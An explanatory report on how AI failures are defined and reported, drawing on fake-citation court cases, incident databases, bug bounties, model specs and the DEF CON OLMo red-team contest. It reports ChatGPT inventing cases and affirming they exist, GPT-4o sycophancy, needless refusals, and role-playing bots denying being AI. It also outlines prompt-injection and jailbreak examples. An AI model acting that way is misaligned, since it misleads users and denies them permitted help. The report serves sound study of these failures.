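# Defining reportable failures of AI systems in incident reporting and bug bounty programmes

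## What is reported, to whom, and in what words

Failure reporting for AI systems means telling someone who can act on it that a chatbot, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) or another AI product has gone wrong. The reporter may be a user, a security researcher or an employee of the company that built the product. The report may go to that company, a public database or a government office. Each recipient has its own rules on what it accepts, and a *reportable failure* is any behaviour of an AI system that such a rule covers. These rules differ a good deal, so the same event can be reportable to one recipient but not to another.

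Developers depend on people to report failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that tests before release catch only the failures that testers anticipate, and that automated monitoring afterwards leaves gaps. It cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. People will report a failure only if they recognise it as one.

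### Invented cases in court

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed it too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of super search engine. He asked it for case law supporting Mata, and then for more. Several of the decisions it produced, with captions, judges' names and citations, did not exist.

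Judge P. Kevin Castel describes what followed in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find the cases. The court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them, and they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, though his accounts of when he asked do not agree. ChatGPT replied that the decision "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. Castel found that Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca had acted in bad faith, and he sanctioned them and their firm.

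In a similar case within the year, Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, sent his own attorney fake citations from Google's chatbot Bard, and the attorney put them in a motion. Cohen had believed Bard was a "super-charged search engine", according to the ABA Journal's *Fake citations in legal brief were generated by Google Bard AI program*. The OECD's *Michael Cohen Submits AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations in Court Filing* (2024) records that this time the judge found no bad faith and imposed no sanctions.

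Both cases are in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, with Mata's brief listed as *Incident 541* and Cohen's motion as *Incident 623*. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) asks whether the harm in these two cases was the expected result of a known failure rate or a sign of a deeper problem that called for disclosure. One could also blame the lawyers, or simply record that harm occurred.

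Language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes "hallucinate", meaning they produce invented material. Even legal research tools that look up real documents before answering hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). If that is how the technology normally performs, a developer learns nothing new from one more fake case. But an error rate known to developers does little to protect a user who has never heard of it. Schwartz testified that it had not occurred to him that the cases could be made up, though Castel did not believe his claim that he remained unaware until May.

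Schwartz blamed the product, telling the court that there must be "a major flaw with the search aspects of the ChatGPT program". The later exchange seems to be better evidence of a fault, because in it ChatGPT said that a case it had invented was real and listed places to find it. Users who doubt an answer often start by asking the chatbot again, and here that check made matters worse.

Castel's order faults the lawyers. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but court rules make attorneys responsible for the accuracy of what they file, and these two had not checked. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a party to the suit, so the order could hardly have settled whether the product was also at fault.

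Calling the episode an incident avoids the question of blame. The OECD defines an AI incident by the harm that follows from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system, so harm from careless use counts. Its online monitor attaches a short explanation to each event, labelled as AI-generated and not the organisation's official view. The explanation in the OECD's *Federal Judge Bans Unverified AI-Generated Legal Filings After ChatGPT Hallucination Incident* (2023) calls the Schwartz affair a "clear AI Incident" because people relied on the output and harm followed. For a similar filing in Chicago, the OECD's *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing* (2025) relies on a clause about breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. It treats the law firm's failure to verify as a sign of how serious the incident was, whereas a developer might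 have offered that failure as an excuse.

The list of victims also depends on who writes it. The database entry for Mata's case names Schwartz, LoDuca and Mata as victims. Judge Castel's list of harms began with the time and money the opposing party spent exposing the deception. It also included the court's time, the arguments Mata may have been deprived of, and harm to the reputations of judges whose names appeared on the bogus opinions.

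*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material. The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 376 in the third quarter, which Charlotin credits largely to better models. He does not think the total is high, all things considered. However, the count includes only cases that came to a court's notice, so it does not give an error rate. Fake citations are also among the easiest legal mistakes to prove, and a free lookup tool can expose them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes that only a careful reader would catch because they look like ordinary legal writing, such as citing a real decision for a point it does not make or offering a concession the client had no need to offer.

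### Three kinds of channel

Someone who wanted to report the invented cases would have had three sorts of place to try.

Developers run their own reporting channels. A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for fault reports that meet published rules, while a disclosure inbox accepts reports but may not pay for them. The staff who read these reports want faults they can reproduce and repair, and they deal only with their own company's products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares twelve reporting systems, lists the bounties of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as open to vulnerabilities, while OpenAI has a separate form for safety incidents. Developers told the researchers that a useful report identifies the model, its version, the product through which the user reached it and the user's location. Coordinating bodies such as CERT/CC, a long-established security centre at Carnegie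 Mellon University, take vulnerability reports about any company's system and help bring the affected parties together.

Editors of public databases, by contrast, want a record of what has gone wrong across the industry, so that others can learn from it and companies feel some pressure. They accept events involving anyone's system, and much of their material comes from the press. An entry in the AI Incident Database requires only an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so little proof is needed. The entry on Mata's case rests on 58 reports, most of them news stories. Editors can also group later cases with the same causes, harms and system under the first one, as "variants".

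Companies must report to regulators by a deadline, but only events that the law treats as grave. The term for these is "serious incident" in the EU AI Act and "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of these laws defines the word "incident" on its own.

Each scheme would treat Mata's brief differently. A vulnerability bounty would be unlikely to cover it, because no attacker exploited anything. The database accepted it. California's law would not cover it, because nobody died and there was no threat of catastrophe. In Europe, whether it had to be reported would depend on how one reads a clause about fundamental rights.

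### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities, incidents and near misses

Five words recur in the rules of all these channels. The first four definitions below follow Longpre and colleagues, with "vulnerability" narrowed to its usual sense among security professionals.

| Term | Kind of thing | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Condition or behaviour | Allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system |
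| Hazard | Condition | May lead to an incident but has not yet done so |
| Vulnerability | Condition | A weakness that someone could exploit to cause harm |
| Incident | Event | Led to harm, loss or a policy violation |
| Near miss | Event | Nearly caused harm but did not |

"Flaw" is the broadest term. It covers problems with or without an attacker, and whether or not they have caused harm yet. A hazard is a flaw that has not yet caused an accident, and a vulnerability is a hazard with a potential adversary. Longpre and colleagues, however, give hazard and vulnerability the same definition and distinguish them only by who uses the word, safety engineers or security professionals. Incidents and near misses are the events that result when these conditions combine with real-world circumstances.

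The OECD counts harm from the *use* of an AI system as an incident, so an incident can occur without any flaw in the model, as when a fraudster uses a translation tool that works as intended to translate scam letters. The AI Incident Database also counts near misses as incidents, but the OECD's definition excludes them.

The following examples are hypothetical. If a medical chatbot gives the adult dose whenever a parent states a child's weight in pounds, but nobody has yet acted on it, that is a flaw and a hazard. If a researcher hides a sentence on a web page that makes an email agent forward her test inbox to a stranger's address, that is a flaw and a vulnerability, and it becomes an incident once somebody does it to a real user. If an accounting agent prepares a large payment to the wrong supplier and a clerk notices before approving it, that is a near miss. If a chatbot tells someone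 that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and he looks it up and finds the right answer, whether this is a flaw depends on whether the developer has a policy, even an implicit one, that its chatbot should get capitals right, and on how often it gets them wrong.

The attack on the email agent was a *prompt injection*, which is text planted by a third party that a model reads and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. People often confuse this with a *jailbreak*, an input that a user writes to get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for a dangerous recipe as part of a story. The user attacks the safeguards in a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

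A programme's *scope* is its published rules on which systems and behaviours it accepts reports about. *Triage* is the recipients' first sorting of reports into those to reject, those to investigate and those to act on at once. Triage can be most of the work of handling reports. At a 2024 contest to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, McGregor and colleagues received 200 submissions over two days and sent most of them back at the first stage of review.

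### Why software has bugs and chatbots have arguments

Software security settled much of this long ago. A program has a specification, written or understood, and a bug is a place where the program departs from it, such as a form that crashes when it should reject an impossible date. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that for security bugs MITRE, which manages the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, also looks for a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Agreement took time. The catalogue dates from 1999, but the shared lists of products and weakness types and a common severity score followed only in the mid-2000s. It helped greatly that two people who run the same input on the same version of a program will usually see the same result and can compare it with what the program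 should do.

A chatbot's specification may amount to "respond helpfully", which is too vague to establish whether a given answer is a failure. Its answers also vary from one run to the next, and everyone expects some of them to be wrong. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is of little use and even thousands may change nothing, but a method for getting past the filter is well worth reporting. Developers would not tolerate some other outputs even once, and Cattell and colleagues concede that deciding where a failure falls between these extremes takes case-by-case judgement. It is also less clear what counts as a repair, which may mean retraining the model or redefining its purpose. Users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they have, so a reporter may return to find the failure gone and have no way to demonstrate it.

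The panel at the OLMo contest dealt with legal advice by redefining the model's purpose. OLMo's *model card*, a developer's document stating what a model is for, how it performs and where it should not be used, made such broad claims that they seemed to include giving legal advice. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel then amended the card to rule out that use. The model had not changed, but an invented legal case, which had counted as a departure from its stated purpose, now counted as the result of using it against instructions. McGregor and colleagues think the disclaimer makes a repeat of the court cases much less likely among responsible users. That may be optimistic, because it assumes that lawyers read model cards.

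The contest judged each report on whether the behaviour was inconsistent with the documentation, whether the evidence supported the claim, and whether it mattered. More generally, any definition of a reportable failure needs a standard for behaviour, a requirement for evidence, and a measure of seriousness. The contest's standard was the developer's own document, but a law or a user's reasonable expectations could serve instead. As evidence, Castel had the history of Schwartz's prompts, which proves that ChatGPT invented cases for him but doesn't show how often it did so for others. The hours that Avianca's lawyers lost are minor compared with a death, but the problem is more serious when the same thing has happened in over two thousand other cases.

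## A flaw as a departure from what the developer said the system would do

The panel at the OLMo contest used a definition from Cattell and colleagues, who count a model's behaviour as a flaw if it is unexpected and falls outside the "defined intent and scope" of the design. The *intent* is the system's stated purpose, including who should use it and how well it should perform. For example, the developer of a malware detector might state that it will wrongly flag one harmless file in a thousand. The *scope* is the limits of what the model is for, not of what a reporting programme covers. Its main use is to exclude known problems that the developer does not expect to fix within a year.

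Under the review procedure that Cattell and colleagues propose, the developer accepts a report only if the behaviour falls inside the scope and goes against the intent. This is surely what they mean, although their definition, taken literally, would make any behaviour outside the scope a flaw. They are less clear about who must find the behaviour unexpected. A court case invented by a model may surprise a lawyer but not the developer. The developer's expectations seem to be the ones that count, because Cattell and colleagues treat mistakes within a model's expected error rate as normal.

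Two years later, Longpre and colleagues dropped the word "unexpected" and replaced intent and scope with a policy that may be explicit or implicit. "Implicit" is probably the most important change, because it means people can report violations of a standard that nobody wrote down.

### Does a flaw need a written standard?

The argument for the stricter definition runs like this:

1. A flaw is a violation of some standard for how the system should behave.
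2. Nobody can show a violation unless someone has stated the standard.
3. So the developer must publish a standard if outsiders are to report flaws.

McGregor and colleagues write, "Without affirmatively stating design intent, there is no way to show violation". For this reason, they wrote new documentation for OLMo before the contest. Benchmark scores record how a model did on a test, but readers cannot tell from them what its designers intended.

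Treating every flaw as a violation of what the developer said separates reports of faults from complaints about taste. However, a system can do harm without contradicting anything its developer wrote. Cattell and colleagues imagine a developer that calls its model unbiased. An auditor agrees, but someone later finds a bias against a group the auditor didn't examine. This is a flaw because the developer's claim was general. If the developer had claimed only that it found no bias among the groups it tested, the discovery would not have contradicted the claim, but the bias would have been just as bad for the people affected. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan raises the possibility that a developer could train a model to secretly serve someone's interests. The developer would be unlikely to mention this in a public document.

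Cattell and colleagues leave some room for such cases. They propose an independent panel to hear disputes, and it could recommend publicising a harmful behaviour even if it lay outside the model's scope. In effect, they concede that some failures deserve a report without being flaws by their definition. OpenAI seems to take a similar view of its own disclosures. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports on "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, and behaviour can be concerning without breaking a rule.

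A system can arguably violate a standard that its developer never stated. A customer can complain about a calculator's wrong sum even if nobody has published a rule that calculators should add correctly. Consumer law in many countries likewise lets buyers expect goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose, whether or not the seller promised it. A reporter could find evidence of an implicit policy in the developer's advertising, the faults it has repaired before, or the product's most common uses. Cattell and colleagues themselves say that people generally learn what a system is meant to do from product descriptions and community feedback.

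Their panel would also rely on unwritten standards, sometimes in the developer's favour. Suppose a model card promises that an image generator will match the demographic make-up of each profession, with no allowance for error. Any deviation would strictly violate that promise, but the panel might decline to recognise a violation if the deviation was within industry norms.

Anyone who dislikes an answer can claim that it broke an implicit policy. Cattell and colleagues suggest a "common use" clause to clarify what users can expect. Under this clause, a purpose enters a model's scope once a certain share of users or number of deployments adopt it, even if the developer never intended it. Legal research might well return to a chatbot's scope this way after the developer had disclaimed it. However, they don't specify the threshold, and the developer of a hosted model usually holds the usage figures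 needed to check whether it has been met.

Even where a written standard is necessary, someone other than the developer can write it. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tested whether AI agents complied with copyright law while working on websites, merchandise and pitch decks. Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest average violation rate, at 27.6%, and the best open-weight model, Llama-4-Maverick, had a rate of 41.0%. These results do not depend on what Anthropic or Meta had promised. Professional bodies and large customers can also write standards. But legislators have written nothing about most of what a chatbot does, such as how warmly it should praise a business plan, and for much everyday behaviour the developer's own document is the only detailed standard.

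### Developers who write their own test

This definition gives the developer considerable power over what counts as a flaw. The developer can lower the standard after a report arrives, as the OLMo panel did when it disclaimed legal advice. The panel acted in good faith, and its warning was useful. The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in another document, but the contest's participants had not seen it. A reporter may therefore have to find out which of a developer's documents set the standard.

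Cattell and colleagues' main safeguard is the independent panel. Reporters could appeal to it if the developer turned them away, and it could examine confidential data that the developer would not show them. The panel could stop a developer from denying a clear breach, but it would mostly judge the system's behaviour against whatever the developer had chosen to write.

Under this definition, the less a developer says about what its system will do, the fewer flaws people can report. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which had an extensive model card, with a model from the French company Mistral, which had a sparse one. Mistral intended other firms to adapt its model and build it into their own systems, and Cattell and colleagues accept that a purpose of this kind rules out many flaw reports. OLMo's documentation for the contest made claims so ambitious that no model could have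 met them, so participants had plenty to report. A company with paying customers has no such reason to overclaim. Chan expects that pressure to show that they follow their specifications could lead developers to write vaguer ones, or to leave out behaviour that they cannot reliably produce.

McGregor and colleagues discuss a partial remedy in which developers list the uses they support and treat every other use as not permitted. Leaving a use off the list would then make the model harder to sell for that use. At present, developers mostly advertise general-purpose models and disclaim particular uses after these turn out badly. Regulators can also require developers to specify a model's intended behaviour. Chan notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to submit such a specification to the EU's AI Office. The duty to document how well the model adheres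 to the specification probably covers only behaviour connected with systemic risks.

### Model cards, usage policies and behaviour specifications

Someone who wants to report a flaw today can check three kinds of document for what the developer said the system would do. Model cards are useful for a model's stated purposes and performance figures, but tend to include little about how it should handle a particular conversation.

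Usage policies are rules for users. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write scam letters has broken the policy, but whether the model has failed depends on whether its developer said it would refuse.

*Behaviour specifications* are the most useful of the three, because they describe the model's own conduct. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out which instructions take priority, what the model must never do, and how it should behave by default. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 version, describes a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI did not write those norms and leaves them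 implicit, but respecting them is now, in effect, its explicit policy. A lawyer could now argue that an invented precedent violates the Spec because it violates the norms of legal work.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains why the model should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened. It is easier to show that a model broke a rule than that it showed poor character. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal covered in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), has more testable rules, such as that a model should fail a task rather than work around a restriction.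 But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so if a current model broke one of these rules, that would show only that the model differs from a plan.

Chan could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as publishers of such documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) describes developers around the world starting to publish them, with little independent guidance on how to write one.

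These documents may state what a developer hopes a model will do rather than what it will do. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's Spec a "north star". *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), cites Reuters for the October update and adds OpenAI's acknowledgement that its current models do not yet fully reflect it. If a flaw has to be unexpected, a developer could cite such a statement to reject almost any report. This is a strong reason to prefer the later definition, under which a violation counts whether or not anyone expected it.

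### Could an outsider show a breach?

How easily someone can identify a departure depends heavily on the clause. One clause of OpenAI's Spec requires the model to follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with an instruction of higher authority. Guo and Wolfe test this with HaikuBot, a chatbot whose developer has told it to answer only with a single haiku. A user asks for three romantic haikus to choose from. Only a single haiku would comply, so anyone with the full transcript can check the response by counting. But users of real products seldom see the developer's instructions, and without them a user would think the single haiku was a fault and be satisfied with three.

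*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier clause on preventing imminent harm. The clause required the model to try to prevent the harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When a prompt called for CPR, the models explained how to perform it, and the AI judges marked them all as non-compliant. The breach was easy to show, but it should not be fixed. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the clause. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Spec says more about following the spirit of instructions as well as their letter, and OpenAI applies this to the Spec's own instructions. That would presumably excuse the CPR advice, but it also lets a developer answer any report based on the Spec's exact words by appealing to their spirit.

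Businesses that build on Claude may give it a human name and personality, and Claude's constitution generally favours following their instructions, but it forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know. If a customer asks whether she is talking to a real person and Claude insists that she is, the transcript is nearly all the evidence she needs to show that Claude broke this rule. The developer could dispute only whether her question was sincere. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who audited models against both companies' specifications, found that many of the remaining failures occur when a model playing a role is asked this kind of question. Others involve made-up figures or irreversible actions by agents. An outsider would often find irreversible actions harder to judge, because he would need to know the agent's instructions and whether anyone had a backup.

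### How often models depart from their specifications

Since 2025, several teams have tried to measure departures from what developers said their systems would do, nearly always by having one AI model grade another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked mainly for faults in the specifications themselves, by writing requests that force a model to choose between two worthwhile values.

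| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 20 prompts for each statement in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; each developer's own model as judge | Compliance of 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google |
| Guo and Wolfe | 596 everyday prompts on 225 clauses of the Model Spec; GPT-5 Thinking as judge | Compliance from 72% (GPT-4o) to 89% (GPT-5 Thinking) |
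| Jakkli and colleagues | Long adversarial conversations based on 205 rules from Anthropic and 197 from OpenAI | Violations fell from 15.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 2.0% (Sonnet 4.6), and from 11.7% (GPT-4o) to 3.6% (GPT-5.2) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Conflicts between values; five OpenAI models, with a majority vote of three judges | All five models failed in 1.1% of random scenarios, and in 5.1% of those on which they disagreed sharply |

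The percentages are not comparable across studies. GPT-4o departed from the Spec in 28% of Guo and Wolfe's simple, everyday prompts, but in only 11.7% of the conversations that Jakkli and colleagues designed to provoke violations. The most likely explanation is that the studies graded answers differently. Guo and Wolfe counted any answer that scored below 6 on a seven-point scale as a failure, while Jakkli and colleagues checked each suspected violation against the specification before counting it. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking their absolute scores too seriously.

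The improvement within each study is better evidence, though it has other possible causes. OpenAI changed its Spec after training the older models, so some of their failures are departures from rules that did not exist when the models were trained. Jakkli and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from training on the specification, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested. Google's low score may not mean much either, because Ahmed and colleagues used rules that Google's researchers wrote in 2022 for a chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan doubts whether these still apply to the company's models.

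Anthropic's own audits try to isolate the constitution's influence. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the method, describes an AI investigator that concentrates on 40 areas where the constitution calls for something different from what any well-behaved model would do. It scores each conversation from -3 to +3, with zero for competent but unremarkable behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored "particularly high" on adherence. The design is sensible, but the audit is not independent, because Anthropic wrote the standard, trained the model and ran the test.

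Zhang and colleagues' results bear most directly on whether outsiders can prove a breach. Their three judges, all leading models of 2025, read the full Model Spec and the same answers, but any two agreed only about 70% of the time. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the Spec's wording. More capable judges might still disagree where a clause has two reasonable readings. Where all five OpenAI models failed the same scenario, Zhang and colleagues often found that principles in the Spec contradicted each other. In such a case, someone who reports that every model breaks a rule may have found a flaw in the Spec.

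Outsiders can run OpenAI's tests. The published instructions, *model spec evals*, include a sample run of about 40 minutes in which GPT-4o mini complied 62% of the time. But the suite averages fewer than three prompts per clause, far too few to show that a model regularly breaks any particular clause. A reporter would have to write many more prompts, and the OLMo panel struggled to decide whether a single bad answer should ever be enough.

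### Flattery, needless refusals and local law

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more likely to flatter and agree with users. The company withdrew the update within days. Its Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, so Ahmed and colleagues count the update as contrary to the specification. OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted different feedback signals in training. The intent-based definition works well in this case because a written rule existed, the model broke it, and the developer had not planned the change.

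Proving flattery from one conversation would still have been difficult, because a warm reply to a business plan might be deserved. A reporter could have submitted the same weak plan to the old and new versions, or presented it once as her own and once as a rival's, and compared the replies. The users most affected were also poorly placed to complain, since people who enjoy praise may not notice that it is empty. Chan similarly argues that a user may never recognise manipulation.

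Even if OpenAI's Spec had contained no such rule, one could have argued that people who ask for an opinion reasonably expect an honest one. That argument seems right, but it has to rest on what users would want on reflection rather than on what they reward at the time. If developers inferred their implicit policies from users' ratings alone, they might conclude that flattery was the intended behaviour.

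Refusals are harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues' study includes a request for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift expensive gadgets, with no moral lesson. If a chatbot declines, people can agree that it refused but dispute whether the request was harmless. A novelist and a teenager planning a theft could send the same request, and the OLMo panel found that whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on the user's state of mind.

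Comparing models from the same company can help show that a refusal was unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues found many unnecessary refusals by looking at requests on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet behaved differently. If one of a company's models writes a story that another refuses to write, the company will struggle to argue that its standards forbid the story. A refusal with such evidence against it should count as a flaw wherever the specification commits the model to being helpful, though rarely an urgent one.

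Developers can also prevent a failure from counting as a flaw by changing what they say the system will do. McGregor and colleagues advise any organisation that is not equipped to judge reports about some use of its model to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse. This is prudent for a small team, but if the prohibition covers medical questions, for example, the model will refuse even harmless ones by design, and the people who asked them cannot report the refusal as a flaw.

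Suppose two people, one in Boston and one in Bangkok, ask a chatbot for a poem mocking the King of Thailand, and both get one. The poem is lawful in the United States, but insulting the king is a serious crime in Thailand. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Spec puts more emphasis than before on "violating applicable laws" as something its highest-ranking rules should prevent. But the word "applicable" doesn't settle which country's laws count, because the user, the company and the computers running the model may be in three different countries, and the model may not have the user's location.

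If a specification is silent about local law, neither poem is a flaw under Cattell and colleagues' definition. Under an implicit-policy definition, one could assume that every developer means to obey the law. But obeying every country's laws everywhere would let the strictest censor decide what people in Boston can read, and few developers would accept that as their policy. The more plausible standard is the law where the user is, perhaps with exceptions that the developer states openly. By that standard, writing the poem is a flaw in Bangkok and refusing to write it is a flaw in Boston. A report of either flaw would have to include the user's location, which is one reason developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need it, and someone who knows Thai law would have to read the report from Bangkok.

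## One bad answer or a systematic flaw

If the user in Bangkok asks for the same poem again, the chatbot may refuse. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a failure in one run and a good answer in the next. A single transcript shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. The failure could be a one-in-a-million slip or a *systematic flaw*, meaning a failure that recurs across many inputs or runs.

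The organisers of the OLMo contest wanted participants to find systematic flaws. The contest was called Generative Red Team 2. (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) It took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. At the previous year's event, participants had collected single examples of models behaving badly. AI Village, the volunteer group behind both events, explained in its announcement of the new contest that a developer can dismiss any one example as statistically irrelevant, because nobody expects a model to be right every time. To show that a finding is not a fluke, a reporter needs a representative set of prompts and a measured tendency to fail. The organisers also admitted that both sides can lie with statistics.

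### The trial at DEF CON

According to McGregor and colleagues, 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports. The judges came from the Allen Institute and from UL Research Institutes, a non-profit safety organisation. They acted as a developer and paid a bounty when a report led them to change OLMo's model card. They paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pool. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a later report from the conference, gives a total of $7,850, shared among 48 people.

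Participants had little guidance beyond a rubric with three headings: significance, evidence and consistency. In the version they saw, AI Village's *Rubric*, significance includes violations of the model card, and consistency concerns whether a published test already covers the behaviour. The organisers told participants to aim for behaviour that no test covered. For example, the main test behind OLMo's claims about harmful requests covered only two kinds of cybercrime, and hackers could think of many more. Someone who contradicted an existing test could still win, but the judges would look more closely at the data. Under evidence, the judges wanted to know how many prompts reporters had, how they had sampled them and what they had done to them.

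McGregor and colleagues compare judging a report to a small peer review, so they started with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. They returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. Most often, the report gave an example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. Even so, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), the judges worked nonstop through the weekend to assess the reports by hand.

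The contest's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not run a prompt fifty times and submit only the failures. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data. Most recipients of reports lack such a record. A member of the public who sends a developer a screenshot may have selected a failure in the same way without meaning to, since people rarely save acceptable answers.

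AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* describes how the judges changed the payments after half a day. They raised the bounty for a report that required a change to the model card tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that produced a violation. They then reviewed the earlier reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. This led to a flood of reports, because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each. At the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, though one could still earn $500 if it exposed a general failure. They reasoned that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, finding a failure takes only 100 attempts on average, so a single failure proves little.

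### The security engineer and the policy researcher

McGregor and colleagues describe two prize-winners, who have also published their own accounts. One, Dustin Farley, whom they call the "security engineer", was new to testing AI and had to ask the judges what a model card was. When he submitted an early report, the judges asked him to quote the statement in the card that he thought was wrong and to compare its failure rate with the one he had observed. He reproduces their reply in *Generative Red Team 2 Review*.

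That night Farley ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at three in the morning. The judges wanted still more data, including examples of what had not worked. They eventually added a warning to the card that small changes to the text of a malicious request could reduce OLMo's refusal rate from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%. At those rates, the model answered about three times as many of these requests as the card had implied. Farley won two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. Another of his reports earned nothing because he ran out of time to count the results.

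One participant was frustrated twice, first when the judges refused single prompts and again when they stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that developers build their programmes around systematic violations but keep a limited reward for single examples.

The "policy researcher" was Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. Shea-Blymyer (2024), in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, recounts that he too began with a jailbreak, then realised that the point was to "approach the model card adversarially". The card he saw did not mention legal advice. He got OLMo to agree with common misunderstandings of the law, but he had to read every response closely to check that it was wrong. He then asked about laws he had made up. When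 he requested a summary of Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill" for a case about food trucks, OLMo supplied one with a bill number. Because the bill does not exist, any summary of it must be false, so nobody needed a lawyer to grade the answer.

He submitted eight such prompts, and the judges asked for 20. He won the prize for the best single report after sending twelve more, and the panel added its disclaimer about professional advice. His evidence was good enough for a warning but would not support an error rate for legal questions in general, because most people who ask chatbots about the law ask about real laws. Shea-Blymyer also has doubts about such percentages. He asks whether a model that refuses 95% of toxic questions in testing will do the same in a particular product, and whether a rate of 90% for questions about left-handed people would justify changing the card.

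A systematic failure can also come from outside the model. Most reports concerned WildGuard, a second model meant to filter out harmful requests and answers. While processing the reports, the judges found that the contest's set-up was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged something, the system asked OLMo to try again with instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal itself. Some failures may have recurred across many prompts only because of this set-up, which participants could not see.

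All this evidence comes from one weekend and one open model, which was less advanced than the leading models even then. The people who judged the reports and changed the rules also wrote the paper. They had no comparison group without a $50 bounty, so their view of what kept Farley going is a plausible guess. They could also explain a rejection face to face, which few developers could do for the public. Prize-winners' accounts agree with the paper on the main facts, but the people who left after their first rejection could probably say more about what was wrong with the process.

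### Forbidden uses and permitted uses

McGregor and colleagues use the term *allowlist* for a list of the only uses a developer supports. OLMo's card worked as a *denylist*, which permits every use except those that have proved unsafe, such as legal advice.

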